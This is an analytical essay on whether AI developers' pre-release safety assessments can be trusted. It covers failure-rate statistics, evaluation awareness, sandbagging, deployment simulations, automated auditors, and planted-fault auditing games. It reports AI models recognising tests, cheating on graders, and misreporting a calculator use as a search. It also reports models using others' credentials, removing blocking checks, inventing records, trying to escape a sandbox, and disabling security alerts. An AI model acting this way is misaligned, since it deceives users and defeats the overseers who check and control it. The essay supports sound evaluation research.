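The 50% failure rate implied by one failed release out of two is meaningless, because these cases are in the table only for being newsworthy. To calculate a real rate, we would have to count every comparable assessment, and it isn't clear which ones are comparable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the sycophantic update was among them, one in five failed. Even if those five are a fair sample, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Counting every minor update and every other model would make the rate look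 much lower, and counting every test run on an unreleased model would lower it further.

None of the six cases was a catastrophe, as defenders of the current system can reasonably point out, but this is limited evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even 60 frontier model releases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a chance of up to 5% per release. The older releases also involved much weaker models, so they are poor evidence about the next release.

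The number of failures is as uncertain as the number of assessments. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was only one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. This is an accusation in a lawsuit, and the state may be counting trivial events alongside serious ones. But if the figure is right, the table's three cases of OpenAI models escaping control are less than 4% of the total.

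The law does little to fill the gap. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not have been reportable under the safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks from internal use, but they file these reports privately, the law sets no minimum standard for their contents, and a single adviser reviews them.

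The known cases also over-represent failures that leave obvious traces. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, and anyone could read the results on GitHub. A model that helps with research could alter a few numbers, hide an unfavourable result or steer its developers towards ideas that won't work. Nobody outside would have a reason to complain, and the staff might think an experiment had disappointed for ordinary reasons.

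## What evidence would show whether the assessments work

A result is good evidence that release assessments work if it would be much more likely with reliable assessments than with unreliable ones. We learn little when a model passes the tests its developer used to train it, because a safe model and an unsafe one would both probably pass.

Suppose an optimist thinks one assessment in 30 misses something serious, and a pessimist thinks one in three does. A developer then releases ten models without a serious surprise. The chance of this record is (29/30)¹⁰, or about 71%, if the optimist is right, and (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, if the pessimist is right. The record is about 41 times as likely if the optimist is right, a ratio called the likelihood ratio. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be about 98% sure of the optimist's.

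This assumes that every miss comes to light. If only half do, the optimist expects a visible surprise in one release out of 60 and the pessimist in one out of six, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. If only a tenth do, it falls to about 1.4 to 1, which is almost no evidence. One surprise in ten releases would favour the optimist by about 3 to 1 if every miss were visible, but the pessimist by about 2 to 1 if half were hidden.

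Waiting for more releases is slow. If half of all misses stay hidden, it would take 23 clean releases to get back to 41 to 1, and by then the newest models might have little in common with the oldest. It is quicker to run studies in which someone already knows the right answer or can check it soon afterwards.

### Does a model behave the same way in a test?

Tests are useful only if a model's behaviour in them predicts its behaviour in real use (external validity). A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) can behave differently than it would in real use.

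Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which researchers from Apollo Research and MATS, an AI safety training programme, gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All the models labelled transcripts as tests too often. That could make them safer in real use if they behave well whenever they classify a situation as a test.

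A model can also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might do so because someone told it to, or to improve its chances of being released. In its August risk report, Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Developers often measure this awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra often did this.

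This makes good results hard to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about rules against covert actions, such as withholding information, before they acted. Covert actions in its tests became about thirty times rarer, but the models also became more likely to recognise the tests, which may explain part of the improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hid an illegitimate shortcut in the software around some difficult hacking problems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the shortcut most of the time. Astra never did, but in about half of the attempts its reasoning discussed how it would be graded. In those attempts, Astra might have avoided the shortcut because it no longer cheats or because it recognised the test. The other attempts are better evidence that it no longer cheats, unless it recognised the test without mentioning this in its reasoning.

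Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI call this kind of reasoning metagaming. It covers any thoughts a model has about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported in March 2026 that it had increased during training.

#### When models did worse in the test

On 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a study in which AI models behaved worse in a safety test than in real work. People usually worry about the reverse. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen gave six models the test, called "Respecting warnings", and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

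Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. But Hsu and Arnesen concluded that recognizing the test mattered less than how the model interpreted its purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they identified that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they interpreted the test as being about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. The success rate across all attempts was 46.1%.

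A model could understandably confuse a warning in a file with an attacker's hidden instruction, because both can be text that the user didn't write and that tells the model to change course. A model that treats resisting such text as the way to pass the test will ignore a genuine warning.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. If the warnings in the test were harder to follow than those in everyday programming, difficulty rather than evaluation awareness would explain some of the gap. The success rates for right and wrong guesses have a similar problem, because a clear warning is probably easier both to identify as the point of the test and to obey. Researchers could separate these effects by telling the model the test's purpose in a random half of the attempts.

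The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better scores also tended to do better in real work, even though the scores were too low. With six models, however, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness with a simple formula. For these six models, the correction calculated earlier for GPT-6.2 would have gone in the wrong direction. But the study covers only one behaviour in one product, so it doesn't show that tests usually exaggerate danger.

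A second case shows how complicated the effect can be. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, just as the normal version did. But the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

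An obvious test would have overstated this model's danger to ordinary users, and a realistic conversation would not have revealed the fault at all. Developers need both kinds of test because some customers also use automated graders. For example, a company might have an AI agent revise a program until it passes a series of checks.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to build tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. Staff take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and delete the model's last answer. The new model writes its own answer, and staff count the bad ones to forecast how it will behave after release. Once the model is released, they can count again in real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

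Models rarely recognised these simulations as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it wrongly labelled as tests. It identified conventional tests almost every time.

The forecasts were fairly accurate too. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded how often it expected 20 kinds of bad behaviour to occur. It also made forecasts for several earlier models in hindsight, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For behaviours that became much more or less common after a release, the method did better than testing with difficult prompts or assuming that nothing would change.

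OpenAI also had automated auditors search for new kinds of misbehaviour, because testing for a list of 20 behaviours can't show whether the list is missing any. The auditors found one, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking: GPT-5.1 had used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI says the method would have caught this before release, and that calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment it found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

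This is direct evidence that a developer can find a failure nobody had listed. But it is a single success, which OpenAI established when it already knew what had happened. And if automated auditors can't recognise some kind of failure, they will miss it both in the simulation and in real conversations, so the method will seem to have caught everything. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, divides the problem of coverage into simulating enough conversations and auditing them well, and more computing power solves only the first.

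OpenAI acknowledges several other limits. It doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may be a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model. OpenAI simulates only the next answer, not the rest of the conversation. It also detects some bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning, which might be harder to interpret in future models.

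Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools, and letting a new model repeat real actions on live systems would be dangerous. OpenAI has another AI model imitate the tools' responses instead. It used 120,000 records of its employees' work with agents based on GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. At first, a system could nearly always tell the simulations from real records. After OpenAI gave the imitating model more information, such as the relevant code and records of earlier responses, the system did little better than guess. But an inconsistent response from an imitated tool can still show the model that it is being tested, as OpenAI conceded in December.

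Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method with public data. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. An outside assessor could therefore check a developer's forecasts without seeing its customers' conversations.

### What counts as a bad answer

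Somebody has to decide which answers are failures, however realistic a test is. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, makes recommendations based on the company's own experience. It warns that when developers call a model safer than the last one, they mean it scored better on tests that somebody built.

Measuring how often a model refuses is a common mistake. As Business Standard explains, a model that refused every question about suicide would do well on such a test, yet someone in crisis may need a sympathetic answer and help finding human support. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

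Single-question tests also miss harm that builds up during a conversation. In an example from Anthropic, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but together they show that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic tests for this by having another AI model play the user and react to each answer. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. OpenAI's deployment simulation might miss such a failure because it produces only one new answer at a time.

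AI models also do much of the grading. They may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. A grader might pass an answer with dangerous instructions because it also contains a warning. Anthropic recommends checking these graders against human experts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that, according to the company, small choices such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question can also change the results.

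Following this advice would make test results better evidence about known dangers, but it would help less with dangers nobody has listed. An AI playing the user may improvise and lead the model into a failure nobody had imagined, but the grader still has to recognise it as a failure.

### Automated auditors

OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power and has them try to make a model misbehave. It calls this adversarial auditing in its 3 December post about measuring alignment. Infobae reports that the auditors found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records without telling the user. One model tried to leave its closed environment to recover lost data.

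An auditor that searches this hard may find problems that a fixed test would miss, but it can't show how common they are, as HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* points out. If an auditor spends a week constructing a situation in which a model steals a password, the result doesn't show how often customers will create a similar one. RBC-Ukraine adds that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources. A second auditor with more of both might reach a different conclusion about the same model.

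OpenAI therefore combines auditing with fixed tests and monitoring. The fixed tests let it compare one model with the next. Monitoring can show how often problems happen, but only in situations that have already arisen. OpenAI adds that the reasons for trusting one generation of models may not be enough to trust the next.

### Planting faults

A developer can measure how often its auditors find faults by planting some in a model. In a planted-fault test, one group gives the model a hidden fault and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. In 2023 a critic of safety policies suggested a similar method, keeping a few known problems secret from the people who design the safeguards.

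Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Anthropic for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system in its training would reward, even if the reward was a mistake. Its training data included invented documents claiming, for example, that such systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the model began adding chocolate to dishes that didn't call for it. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

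Four teams then investigated the model, and the three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages and read its answers, which is roughly the position of an outside assessor with ordinary access. Four teams and one fault are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal.

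Results with more models and other faults have been less encouraging:

- **AI agents as auditors.** In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent playing the same game found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. A version that combined many investigations found it in 42%.
- **Hidden abilities.** For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had one team train models, some of which deliberately underperformed. The other team couldn't reliably tell which ones they were. Training the models on a correct example restored their full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.
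- **More kinds of fault.** Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help an AI auditor that used them. Faults planted through invented documents were easier to find than those planted through examples of the behaviour.

The auditors' success therefore depends heavily on how the fault got into the model, so it is risky to assume they would do as well with natural faults. Planted faults may be easier to find, partly because the auditors know they are in an exercise and keep looking. The training used to plant a fault may also leave traces in the data or the weights. Most importantly, somebody had to think of the fault before planting it, so an auditor who has read the same research may think of it too.

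Some planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the model to hide them. GPT-4o's flattery, a natural fault, was visible in ordinary conversations. Researchers might make planted faults more natural by doing what Anthropic did when it trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks. The researchers there chose bad training conditions and then observed what kinds of misbehaviour resulted.

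#### Estimating what the auditors missed

Planted faults can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for ordinary software in the early 1970s. Suppose a developer plants ten faults, and its auditors find eight of them along with 40 natural faults. If they find natural faults at the same 80% rate, there were 50 in total, and ten remain. If they find natural faults at only half that rate, there were 100, and 60 remain. The estimate therefore depends on how easy natural faults are to find compared with planted ones, and that is the assumption we have most reason to doubt.

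These tests can produce strong evidence quickly. Suppose good auditors would find 90% of planted faults and poor ones would find 50%. If a team finds nine out of ten, the odds shift by about 40 to 1 towards the team being good. That is almost as strong as the evidence ten clean releases gave for the optimist's view when every miss came to light. Misses can't stay hidden in these tests, because somebody knows where the faults are.

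A developer could make this part of its real assessments. A separate group would mix altered models in with genuine candidates for release, without telling the assessors which ones or how many. Including unaltered models would show how often the assessors raise false alarms. The altered models would have to stay in a secure environment, since some would be dangerous.

### What each side should predict

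Other evidence will come from the developers' ordinary work. It will be more convincing if both sides commit themselves beforehand to what they expect.

| Evidence | If assessments are reliable | If they often miss unlisted dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts recorded before release | Accurate rates, and few problems of a new kind | Accurate rates for listed problems, but new kinds keep appearing |
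| Who finds problems first | Mostly testers, before anyone uses the model | Mostly staff, customers or victims |
| Near misses | Few, and mostly of known kinds | Many, often with a mechanism nobody had considered |
| Repeat assessment by outsiders | Similar findings | Serious problems that the developer had not listed |
| How long problems stay hidden | Days or weeks | Months or years |

Both sides could accept OpenAI's forecasts for 20 known behaviours and still disagree about problems nobody anticipated, because critics don't claim that developers are bad at counting problems they have already identified. A forecast of how many problems of a new kind will appear in the first six months after release would be more informative. If a developer expects one and five appear, it either understands the model poorly or has been very unlucky, since with an average of one, five or more would appear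 by chance only about once in 270 such periods.

Before a public release, only the developer and its partners can find problems, which we have to consider when we ask who finds them first. The failures in OpenAI's model for long tasks are still informative, because they emerged only when staff used it. OpenAI built tests from those failures and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. This is good evidence that a developer can test for a problem it has already seen, which few critics would dispute.

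Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace messaging service. The agent decided that this included security alerts and switched them off. Unauthorised changes to monitoring are a known risk, but few people would have thought to test whether asking an agent not to send messages could cause one. A developer that records such cases should report them per hour of use, because more agents will produce more near misses even if each agent is as safe as before. It should also report any changes in its monitoring.

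Independent assessors can check a developer's conclusions, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when each ran its own tests on the other's public models. Anthropic said OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its own models. Sequitur Research and OpenAI disagreed about GPT-6.2's ability in biology, and thezvi reports that another firm, SecureBio, found the model had improved in some ways and become worse in others. Such disagreement suggests that at least one result depends on how the assessors tested, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

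Two teams that work separately can also estimate how many problems both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it has probably found about half of all the problems, which would make 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. If both teams tend to miss the same kinds of problems, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

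In the assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November, Apollo Research will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. According to thezvi, Apollo will also publish a list of questions it couldn't answer. That list could be as useful as the findings, because it will show readers where a clean result means very little.

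Finally, we need to know how long problems stay hidden. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company found its three break-ins by searching records of old tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Evidence of the earliest break-in had been in Anthropic's files since April. Other developers could search their records the same way, and each search would add data on the delay between a failure and its discovery.

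The delay makes a clean record much weaker evidence. Suppose that half of all serious misses come to light within six months of release, half of the rest within the next six months, and so on. Suppose also that a developer has released a model every two months, most recently two months ago, and that no serious miss has come to light in the assessments of its last ten models. That record favours the optimist by only about 10 to 1, compared with 41 to 1 if every miss came to light immediately. The newest model adds the least evidence, because a serious miss in its assessment would have only about a one-in-five chance of having come to light by now.
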